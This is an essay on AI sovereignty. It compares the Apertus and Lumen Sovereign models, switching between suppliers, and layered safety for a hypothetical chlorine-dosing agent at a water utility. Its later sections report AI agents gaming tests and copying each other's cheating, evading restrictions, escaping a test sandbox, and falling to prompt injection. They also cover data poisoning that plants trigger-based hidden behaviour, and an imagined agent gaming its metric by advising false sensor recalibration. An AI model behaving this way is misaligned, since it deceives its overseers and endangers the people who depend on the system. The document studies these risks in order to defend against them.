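### Apertus and Lumen Sovereign

Switzerland and Britain have started training models without waiting for such rules. They have made opposite choices about what to publish.

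Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They first released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, using about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and methods for reconstructing the training data under a licence that permits commercial use.

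This openness allows more kinds of inspection than weights alone would. An engineer at the utility could search the training data for documents on water treatment in her own language. If she found almost none, she would have reason to distrust the model's dosing advice even before testing it. Researchers could also compare the intermediate versions to see when a fault appeared.

Apertus also shows why people need to say whose sovereignty they mean. It is a domestic model for a Swiss canton but a foreign one for the utility, which is in an EU member state. Even so, the utility could inspect Apertus more thoroughly than a closed model from its own country.

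Cosine intends to sell Lumen Sovereign, a planned model. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* lists three ways to deploy it: in the cloud, in a private section of a cloud, or on the customer's own machines with no outside network connection. The last option would give an operator the second arrangement in the table, with a domestic vendor.

Banks, telecoms companies and defence firms have joined a coalition to help set Lumen's requirements. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) reports that members signed memoranda of understanding for the design phase, a much weaker commitment than buying the product. In *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026), the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) also promises to take part in that phase. Early target uses include money-laundering investigations, clinical trial coordination and legal document review, so the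 first customers would mostly use Lumen for office work rather than to control equipment.

Mobile News reported a target of deployment by the end of 2026, but Cosine's roadmap now puts the commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027, with early access for coalition members before that. The roadmap includes an intermediate version with a trillion parameters, 49.2 billion of them used at a time. At one byte per parameter, that version would fill a terabyte of memory, compared with 70 gigabytes for the larger Apertus model, and few water utilities have machines that could run it.

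Cosine's roadmap also does not identify a starting model for its main training phase, an "expert-expansion CPT phase". CPT usually stands for continued pre-training, which means further training of an existing model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign UK Industry Coalition* promises to train Lumen entirely on British soil. A bank that wanted to know what the model had learned, and from whom, would need to ask about the starting weights as well as the location of the computers.

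The public support that Cosine specifies for Lumen is computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Cosine gives no value for that time and mentions no cash grant. It describes the model as "backed by" the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, but that sum is for the whole programme. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls Cosine one of the companies selected under the programme.

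Coverage of Lumen includes two other figures, neither of which is a grant to Lumen. According to Mobile News, the government invested £225 million in Isambard-AI, which also serves medical, climate and AI safety research. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* mentions £400 million that Starmer pledged for sovereign computing at the event where Cosine presented Lumen.

### Computing abroad, authority at home

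People who want local control disagree about whether the computers must be local too. In *Sovereign-by-Design A Reference Architecture for AI and Blockchain Enabled Systems*, Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) say they must be. They treat sovereignty as a property that engineers design into a system, like reliability. They call a component sovereign to the extent that stakeholders control its ownership, deployment, development and verification within a defined jurisdiction.

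Esposito and colleagues' design starts with computers inside the jurisdiction and adds layers for identity, tamper-resistant records, data, AI and applications. At the utility, the agent would have an identity that no foreign company could revoke. It could use only models from an approved register, and the plant's applications would have to keep working if the model were replaced. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that limiting AI to sovereign infrastructure can reduce capability, because it may rule out some proprietary models.

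They also think a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, is indispensable. That is a strong claim for a position paper that includes no test of a working system. A blockchain could help several organisations that do not trust one another to keep a common record, but a single utility that has to convince one regulator could manage with a signed log and a copy held by the regulator.

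Das (2026) argues in *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* that the computers can be anywhere if the authority to act on their output stays local. He separates a "compute plane", which prepares an action, from an "authority plane", which decides whether the action may take effect.

Suppose an agent running in a data centre abroad proposes raising the chlorine dose to 1.9 mg/L. Before the change takes effect, a protected component under the utility's authority checks the proposal's source, purpose and destination, and whether anyone has revoked the agent's permission. If these checks pass, the component issues an authorisation for that dose only. A checkpoint beside the pump controller then confirms that the authorisation matches the dose about to take effect, marks the authorisation as used and lets the dose through. If the connection fails and the agent resends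 the message, the checkpoint refuses the duplicate. It also refuses any dose whose authorisation is missing or out of date.

The checkpoint works much like the separate approval program that Dobrin and Chmiel describe, but Das applies it to borders and the release of data as well as to physical actions. A hospital could let a foreign model analyse scans but require its own approval before any result reached another institution. Slow work, such as verifying machines and loading policies, happens in advance, so only a short local check remains when an action is due. This speed would matter to a bank that approves thousands of payments a second, though it hardly matters for 27 doses a day.

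Das's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Das wrote it as an independent inventor, and it is not a standard. It expires on 14 March 2027 unless he replaces it, and according to its own notice, it should be cited only as work in progress. Proposals on Futurium, a discussion site that the European Commission hosts, call for similar care because they are not Commission policy.

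The design protects the pump better than the data. The pump is in the utility's plant, where staff can trace every cable connected to it. The prompts are in another company's data centre abroad, where they must normally be readable for the model to process them. An administrator there, or an official with a court order, could copy them and bypass the utility's checkpoint. Das requires every route by which protected data could leave to pass through such a checkpoint, but the utility has no practical way to confirm this in a data centre it doesn't run.

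Das also doesn't specify who holds the authority, which could be the operator, a regulator, the cloud provider or several of them signing together. If the provider held it alone, the arrangement would be more complicated, but the utility would still depend on the provider as it did before.

Even if the utility held all the keys, it could only refuse proposals. If the vendor closed the utility's account, the checkpoint beside the pump would keep working but would have no proposals to approve, and no authorisation the utility signed could make a foreign company keep its servers running. Similarly, a national regulator's power to block a foreign model does not enable it to keep that model available.

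The preset dose would keep the water safe that Tuesday. To keep getting AI advice as well, the utility would need a second model that it had already tested and could run without the vendor. If it downloaded one only after the account closed, it would not know whether the model would propose two hazardous doses a year or 20.

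## The case for several replaceable suppliers instead of self-sufficiency

Some people in this debate argue that almost nobody can control every part of an AI system, so sovereignty should mean little more than being able to replace every supplier an institution depends on. For example, a utility that has already tested a second model can lose its first one without much trouble.

### Why full control is out of reach

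*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. A country can hold a position through its companies or through its territory, and the two may differ widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Neither kind of position alone gives the government control.

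National language models depend heavily on hardware from one American company, Nvidia. Multiplayer.it's *Il paradosso della sovranità digitale* reports a Counterpoint Research survey of more than 170 national AI projects outside the United States and China, in which 92% of the models used Nvidia hardware.

China comes closest to having every layer, but it still lacks computing capacity. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei cannot close the gap quickly because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of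 Nvidia's.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that full control is infeasible for almost every country. It treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means choosing which dependencies to accept, on what terms, and with what alternatives.

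They suggest that governments ask four questions about each layer: whether losing it would stop everything else, whether policy could improve the country's position within three to five years, whether there are real alternatives, and, if not, what would reduce the exposure. The water utility could ask similar questions. It can replace its cloud company within weeks if it prepares, and although it cannot replace the makers of advanced chips, keeping a spare server would cover much of the risk of an embargo.

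Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and all four gain when other countries keep buying American technology. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings. Its advice to keep buying from abroad deserves more scrutiny than the evidence of concentration, which doesn't depend on Brookings.

### Being able to switch

Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, offers a more practical test in his Carnegie Endowment essay *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He asks whether a country can still make consequential choices, such as switching providers or imposing conditions on them. He calls this ability agency. It depends on interoperability, which lets a customer change one part of a system without rebuilding the rest.

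Interoperability would mostly require routine preparation at the utility. The connecting software would send prompts in a format that many suppliers accept, and require a reply with a dose, a unit and a duration. The utility would keep the prompts, logs and test cases in its own files. Switching models would then mean changing an address in the settings. Even a model on a laptop can fit this arrangement, because the free program llama.cpp, which *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) describes, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service.

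Two models can share a format without being equally safe. Both may return "1.9 mg/L for two hours" when only one has accounted for the note about the freshly cleaned sensor. The utility could check for such differences by running the second model in shadow mode, with nobody applying its doses. After a year it would have 10,000 proposals from each model to compare.

Belli warns that interoperability is useless without alternatives to switch to. He also wants openness, including reusable code and open standards, but points out that a country without people who can modify or audit open technology remains passively dependent on it. A utility that downloads a model is similarly dependent if it has nobody who can work out why the model's answers changed after an update.

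Open weights also allow an option between renting a closed model and running one in-house. Several competing cloud companies can host the same open-weight model. If one closes the utility's account, the utility can send its prompts to another, and most of its test results still apply. The utility should still repeat a sample of the tests, since some hosts compress models to save memory, which can change the answers.

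### What American "sovereign" products leave unchanged

Many governments try to get both control and the best technology by buying "sovereign" products from American companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, July 2026), a brief published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examines what five of these companies sell. It concludes that the products often change how buyers depend on the companies without ending that dependence.

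The researchers used company announcements and other public information, and counted only projects that met set definitions. For example, an Nvidia data centre counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". By June 2026 they had found these AI factories in 25 countries, and 18 projects under the OpenAI for Countries programme. About half of the 18 projects involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six concerned only education.

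| Product | What the customer gains | What remains with the American company |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI factories | Domestic computers, often run by a national telecoms company | Chip design, and software that makes a change of chip supplier expensive |
| Cloud run by the American company with extra controls | Local data, and in Microsoft's case encryption keys that the customer holds | Ownership and operation, under US law |
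| Cloud run by a domestic partner, such as France's S3NS on Google technology | Domestic operation, and a shield against American demands for data | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud in the customer's own facility | Service that can continue when outside links fail | The technology, and possibly some means of disruption |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local hosting in some projects, and adaptation to local languages | The model, which the customer cannot inspect or independently retrain |

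A domestic operator gives a hospital real protection against American demands for patient records, but little against changes to its diagnostic model, because the model's developer still decides those. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) argue in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that buyers of "sovereignty as a service" negotiate away key parts of the control they want.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that smaller suppliers outside the United States also all had notable foreign dependencies, such as Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud or a model from a foreign laboratory.

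The study relies on public information, so it shows what companies offer better than how their services would hold up in a dispute. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have all given money to the Stanford institute, and one of the four researchers consults for Google, which makes the study's criticism of those companies' products more credible. The researchers' recommendation is close to Brookings's. They advise customers to accept some dependence and choose products that widen their options, including open-source AI.

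### What a local model costs

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, though estimates differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months. It cites tighter American chip controls and new barriers to distillation, or training a model on another model's output. On the index it uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

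*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind when the questions are public, but eight to ten months behind when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The utility should therefore keep its own test cases secret from every supplier.

A lag of three or even nine months may not matter to a waterworks. If last spring's best model could propose chlorine doses well enough, an open-weight model that matches it today can too. The cost of running the model may matter more than the lag.

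The figures in this example are invented. If the agent handles 10,000 prompts a year, each containing 20,000 tokens, renting a model at €3 per million tokens would cost €600 a year. Running a model on two purchased servers, one of them a spare, would cost about €20,000 a year including electricity, if the servers cost €40,000 each and last five years.

Staff could cost far more than the machines. Keeping a technician on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, or €350,000 a year at €70,000 each. But the utility does not need round-the-clock staffing, because the controller can apply its preset dose until someone arrives in the morning. Half a technician's time, at €35,000, might be enough, so a good safe state makes local control much cheaper. The total would still be around €55,000, about ninety times the cost of renting. Ten utilities could share the staff and the servers,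 though a mistake in the shared system would then affect all ten.

Using an open-weight model through a cloud company avoids most of this expense. Mozilla found that such models are also much cheaper to use than the leading American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

### When a weaker model is good enough, and when it is dangerous

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive work, including back-office automation. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* gives a small example, a laptop test of three sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, each with reasoning mode on and off. Every version extracted at least 39 of 40 data items correctly and made at least 13 of 14 software calls correctly. Results were worse on more precise work, where the smallest model got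 at most three of six text-search patterns right.

Proposing a dose in a fixed format resembles the tasks the models did well. But a perfect score on 14 software calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%, so the utility would need many more tests. It would also have to test the exact settings it planned to use, because turning on the largest model's reasoning mode cut its score for writing short functions from ten out of ten to five.

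For overdoses, a weaker model can be safe enough if the cap is reliable. If the model proposes 20 hazardous overdoses a year instead of two, a cap that fails on 1 in 57,000 of them would let one through about every 2,850 years, well within the target of at most one every 1,000 years.

A weaker model is more dangerous where the cap offers no protection, as with underdoses and bad advice. It might, for example, make up a maintenance record. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models have fallen slightly further behind on newly added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model is likely to make things up.

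A weaker model may also be a poor choice for defence against hackers, who can use whatever model works best. A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. A waterworks may take months to install updates. A policy of buying domestic products makes the plant less safe if it leaves security staff with a model that overlooks an urgent fix.

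### The European dispute of June 2026

After a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, European researchers agreed that Europe was too exposed but disagreed about what to do. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects their views.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that more investment in European AI is the answer, because Europe could not match models like Mythos or Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that make the most advanced chips, as Tanner and colleagues point out.

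Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models because American ones can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in AI models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She warned that anyone who waits until others have built the structures will have little room to shape them.

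According to Tanner and colleagues, supporters of the EuroStack initiative want about €300 billion over ten years, and even that would pay for shared infrastructure but not a complete set of AI technology. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Europe lacks the necessary data centres and power generation, and that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind.

Much of the disagreement depends on what Europe needs the models for. Röttger's argument is strongest for work that requires the best model available, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. A European model a year behind would be a poor substitute for that work, but it might be good enough to run a chlorine agent. Rieck's argument is strongest for services that must continue during a diplomatic crisis, when keeping an adequate model running matters more than having an excellent one.

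The two policies can also support each other. A buyer with a usable alternative can bargain harder over a contract, and Tanner and colleagues, who argue against self-sufficiency, cite Airbus as a precedent for countries pooling their strengths in AI. But the two policies compete for money, and Europe could spend billions on a model before it was good enough to give buyers any leverage.

### What European companies buy

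Most European companies choose AI for performance and value, according to the researchers and executives in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Francesca Musiani of the French research organisation CNRS expects many companies to resist fully sovereign systems if they believe these will cost more or perform worse. Companies in finance and energy, which regulators watch closely, tend to care more about sovereignty, as do those with valuable trade secrets.

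Several large firms mix suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. Raconteur presents this as protection against a "kill switch". Mixing suppliers gives that protection only if another model can take over each task. If a company uses an American model for design and a Chinese one for translation, losing either still stops some of its work.

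This evidence is mostly expert opinion and company statements, not purchase records. Figures in LeMagIT's *La « souveraineté » par les géants de la tech* suggest that firms do care about sovereignty. In a 2025 report by the IT services company Kyndryl, three quarters of executives feared that geopolitical risks would affect their data in the cloud, and 65% were changing their cloud strategies in response to new requirements. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide sovereign cloud spending to rise by 35.6% this year. These figures cover cloud services in general, so they don't show that companies would accept a weaker AI model.

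Companies' preferences are also limited evidence of what a water utility should do. A carmaker that loses its AI tools for a week loses money, and it can weigh that loss against the savings. The people who drink a utility's water bear much of the risk but do not choose its AI supplier.

### Suppliers that fail together

Supporters of sovereignty reply that a contract binds the vendor but not the vendor's government. If that government orders the vendor to stop, the utility may get its money back but will still be without the model. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, criticises executives who choose models without asking who ultimately controls them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and they read such promises as an admission that American law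 still applies to the companies. The companies might lose, or win months later. Tanner and colleagues also recommend contractual safeguards but concede that these have limits under geopolitical stress.

Röttger's trade threats are meant to address this weakness by putting pressure on the government itself. They work best if they deter it from ordering a service to be stopped. Once a service has stopped, tariffs may take months to have any effect, and a government that believes its national security is at stake may accept the cost.

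The supporters also object that suppliers in the same country can fail together. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the strongest rivals of the big American companies are also American. Suppose each of two vendors has a 5% chance of cutting off the utility in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 400. But if one percentage point of each vendor's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance is about 1 in 86. Adding a third vendor from the same country lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 1 in 99. Replacing one of the original two with an equally reliable vendor elsewhere brings it back to 1 in 400, provided the two share no other weakness, such as reliance on the same cloud company.

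A water utility that already has accounts with two American suppliers gains more from adding a supplier in another jurisdiction than from adding a third American one. A Chinese open-weight model running on the utility's own server would qualify, although a regulator might object to Chinese software in a waterworks. A European vendor might raise fewer objections but cost more.

The utility cannot assume it will always have a new open-weight model to download. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in June that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing them, and argued that Europe needs several providers of its own. A stored copy would keep proposing chlorine doses as well as it did when the utility tested it, but it would get worse every month at defending against attackers with newer models.

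## How much protection each layer gives

A utility's own copy of a model has the same faults as the original, so the utility needs other layers to catch them. Researchers have tested, in separate studies, written safety instructions, an enforcement program outside the model, and the vendor's training. The studies used different tasks and models, so a low failure rate in one does not show that the layer it tested is stronger than the others.

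### Restrictions that an agent can ignore

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published results from ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks behind their argument for controllability. Each task gives an agent a job, a restriction and something it must not do. The agent counts as failing to yield if it makes real progress towards the forbidden goal despite the restriction. For example, one task asks for a guide to protecting a company's access keys but tells the agent to begin by collecting the real ones. The researchers put fake keys and passwords on the test machines to see whether the agent would try to collect them.

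The tasks fall into six categories of 150 each: maintaining unauthorised access to a system, tampering with trusted software, running unauthorised commands, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules or monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. The main model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. The table shows how often the agent resisted, overall and in two of the three categories where Li and colleagues stress that the add-ons helped little. In the third, extracting hidden instructions, the agent resisted around 60% to 63% of the time with or without the add-ons.

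| Tasks | No added safeguards | Public safety skills | Automatically selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

Both kinds of add-on relied on instructions that the agent could ignore, just as it could ignore an order that the utility's engineer types into the chat. Neither enforced anything from outside the agent. A "skill" here is mostly a written instruction, such as an order not to archive sensitive folders. The automatic version wrote new instructions after sessions that went badly and gave the agent up to eight relevant ones at the start of each later session.

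The study shows a gap, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the proposed remedy, an enforcement program, would close it. Such a program might have stopped most of the failures.

Even the improvement of four or five percentage points is uncertain. The agent without add-ons had 15 minutes per task and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and five retries. An agent with less time has less opportunity to do harm, so the add-ons may account for only part of the improvement. The 63% also does not predict results in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the tasks using known tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

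### A program that refused 704 times

Dobrin and Chmiel tested outside enforcement in a trial reported in June 2026. An adversary attempted 1,000 changes to a system that can modify its own components, while their safety kernel controlled which changes were allowed. The kernel blocked all 704 changes that targeted protected parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless, so it did not stop the attacks simply by blocking everything. When the operator's stop switch was on, the kernel blocked 300 further changes, including harmless ones.

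Dobrin and Chmiel built the kernel, the governed system and the adversary, so the adversary used attacks they had already thought of. They also assumed that the adversary could not obtain the operator's signing key. The governed system was a deterministic program that models the world and improves itself, not a language-model agent. A language model might find a route that this adversary never tried, such as persuading an employee to approve a change.

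If the 704 attempts had been independent and typical of real attacks, they would show with 95% confidence that the kernel fails less than once in about 235 attempts. The utility's cap needs a failure rate below 1 in 2,000. The attempts also repeatedly targeted the same few protected parts, so they are weaker evidence than 704 independent tests would be.

The 63% in one study and the zero in the other aren't directly comparable, because the systems, tasks and attackers all differed. Containment outside a model can also fail. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* reports that, before the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their protected test environment unnoticed.

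### How much models differ in honesty

The best evidence that a vendor's training matters comes from tests that give many models the same opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. Its cheating test has 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

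"Cheating" here means reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. It might look up the answers, or skip the work and report success. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to do this in training. If the reward depends only on a check, a model may learn to pass the check without doing the work.

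Suppose the utility judges its agent by how often the outlet sensor reads close to 0.8 mg/L. The agent might cheat by advising the engineer to recalibrate the sensor until it reads 0.8, rather than proposing doses that bring the chlorine to that level. The dose would never change, so the cap would have nothing to reject, and the agent's record would look excellent while the water had too little chlorine.

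The 25 scenarios measure cheating but not honest mistakes, so a model could score 0% and still misjudge how much chlorine the town needs in a warm week. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists cybersecurity, data protection and bias among the areas that the tracker's 17 tests cover, but it doesn't list the control of physical equipment. A score of 0.8% also doesn't mean that 80 of the utility's 10,000 doses a year would be dishonest, because most dosing decisions offer no loophole to exploit.

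Cheating rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok was again among the worst, at 78%. Both tests found very large differences between models, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage. A utility choosing between vendors could use the tests to rule out the worst models, then test the rest on its own dosing records.

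Neither test isolates safety training, because the models also differ in size, data and ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes nearer to doing so by comparing closely related models on identical tasks. Those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, cheated substantially more. A vendor's training can therefore cause cheating as well as reduce it. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise says developers must design training tasks carefully to avoid rewarding unintended solutions.

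These results matter even more to a utility that hosts its own model. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often on Gray Swan's test, though closed models had the two highest rates that iAfrica reports. Open-weight models were also generally easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against an Nvidia model. The utility's model reads maintenance notes, so anyone who can write one could attempt such an attack.

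Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that organisations that host an open-weight model themselves need to know it has reasonable alignment built in. Gray Swan developed some of its tests with Nvidia but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result makes favouritism towards the company less likely.

### Why three AI checks may count as one

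An operator that does not fully trust one model might ask several to check each other. This works only if one model's error does not make the next model more likely to err. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that seeing another agent cheat can make a model more likely to cheat.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 94% of those that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested showed the same tendency, as did two small open-weight models. Claude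 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the teammate's cheating.

Suppose three agents at the utility check each dose in turn, and each, working alone, would pass 7% of bad doses. If they judge independently, all three will pass about one bad dose in 2,900. If the second and third can see earlier approvals and follow them 94% of the time, all three will pass about one in 16. These rates come from programming problems and may not hold for chlorine, but they show how little protection the extra agents could add when they can see earlier approvals.

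Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Vaid had a separate AI reviewer read each submission, and it performed well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated as well. The utility should consider keeping rejected proposals out of the agent's later prompts, although Vaid did not test whether this helps.

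The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, 20% of agents copied it, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record showed the cheat as accepted. A second opinion on a chlorine dose is therefore more useful before the first approval appears in the log, and more useful still if the reviewers cannot see one another's verdicts.

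The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating may also have spread between agents in real incidents in 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strong the spread is, because the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to copy their peers, even when those peers misbehave.

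Using a different vendor for each check removes some shared weaknesses but not all. In a large 2025 competition, attacks that beat one company's model often worked on other companies' models too, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. A numerical cap does not share this weakness, because its result depends only on the dose and not on any argument that comes with it.

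### What local hosting cannot remove

Moving a model to the utility's own server changes who can switch it off, but not what it has learned. With the same weights and settings, it will make the same kinds of mistakes in the plant as in an American data centre, and any hidden behaviour will remain.

Such behaviour can come from poisoned training data, examples someone has planted to teach a model a response to a trigger, such as a name. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data has little or no effect alone but creates a hidden behaviour once a developer adds clean data of the same kind. In one experiment, the finished model answered mostly in German when a prompt contained a certain name, and never did so otherwise.

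Many safety checks examine training data one set at a time. Clarke and colleagues' result means that a set can pass such a check and still cause harm when combined with another. An engineer who searched the published training data of a model like Apertus could learn a lot about the model's strengths, but she could not conclude from harmless-looking parts that the whole was safe. If the utility bought a set of dosing examples and combined it with its own clean records to train a local model, it would need to test the finished model as well as inspect each set.

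Clarke and colleagues summarise two earlier results that make the problem harder. Souly and colleagues found that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean training data, so a larger training set does not automatically protect a model. Dubiński and colleagues found that standard treatments could suppress bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resembled the training material.

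Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small open-weight models and data they had made themselves, and they did not test the first, largest stage of training. The experiments show what can happen, but not how common it is in the models people download. Still, they expose a weakness in the utility's plan to run a second model in shadow mode for a year. If the trigger never appears in those 10,000 prompts, the model will pass every test, and an attacker who knows the trigger can choose when it first appears.

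Hidden behaviour can also arise by accident. Developers often train a new model on the output of several older ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one of the older models behaves badly in its speciality, the new model might behave badly only in that speciality, where general tests would miss it. The nationality of the laboratory and the location of the server don't prevent this.

Local hosting makes some outside limits easier to impose. The utility can run its server without an internet connection, so a model with a hidden instruction to send plant data abroad couldn't send it. The utility can also freeze the version it has tested. But the protection against leaks comes from the lack of a connection, which is architectural control, and freezing a version also preserves any trigger in it. Local hosting itself adds no protection against a wrong dose.

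### When layers multiply protection

Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If an approval program and a separate cut-off at the pump each missed 1 in 100 hazardous doses independently, together they would miss 1 in 10,000. With two hazardous doses a year, one would get through every 5,000 years on average.

That figure holds only if the cut-off misses no more than 1 in 100 of the hazardous doses that the approval program missed. Testing the cut-off on ordinary hazardous doses does not establish this, because whatever made the approval program miss a dose might make the cut-off miss it too.

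A faulty flow meter could do this. The limits are in milligrams per litre, but the pump is set in chlorine per hour, so the controller multiplies the approved dose by the measured flow. If the meter reads double the true flow, an approved dose of 2.1 mg/L puts 4.2 mg/L into the water, which is above the legal limit. The model proposed a reasonable dose, the approval program found it below 2.5 mg/L, and the engineer saw nothing odd. A cut-off that calculates the dose from the same meter will also get 2.1 mg/L.

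If that happened once in 50 years, the town would get a harmful dose about once in 50 years, not once in 5,000. Making either check ten times more reliable would barely change that rate. A cut-off with its own chlorine sensor would help far more, even if it were no more reliable than the current one.

Better training also reduces the risk. If it cuts hazardous proposals from 20 a year to two, it helps as much as a cap that fails a tenth as often. But the model's behaviour can also change how well the cap works. Suppose the approval program fails only when two proposals arrive at once. Random mistakes will rarely trigger this failure, but a model that has learned that paired proposals get through, and is trying to reach its target by any route, may trigger it every time. The approval program would then miss nearly all of that model's hazardous doses instead of 1 in 100.

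The agents in ControlBench often looked for other routes after meeting a restriction, so this concern is realistic. An operator that relies on outside enforcement still has reason to choose an honest model, because a cap tested with a cooperative model may work differently with one that cheats.

The next table applies these points to the utility. Its entries are judgements about how the layers work, not measurements.

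| Failure | Vendor's training | Vendor safeguards | Dose cap outside the model | Local hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes 9 mg/L | Makes it rarer | Little help | Blocks it | No effect |
| Agent proposes 1.0 mg/L in a warm week | Makes it rarer | Little help | Lets it through | No effect |
| Agent advises recalibrating a correct sensor | Main protection | Little help | Nothing to block | No effect |
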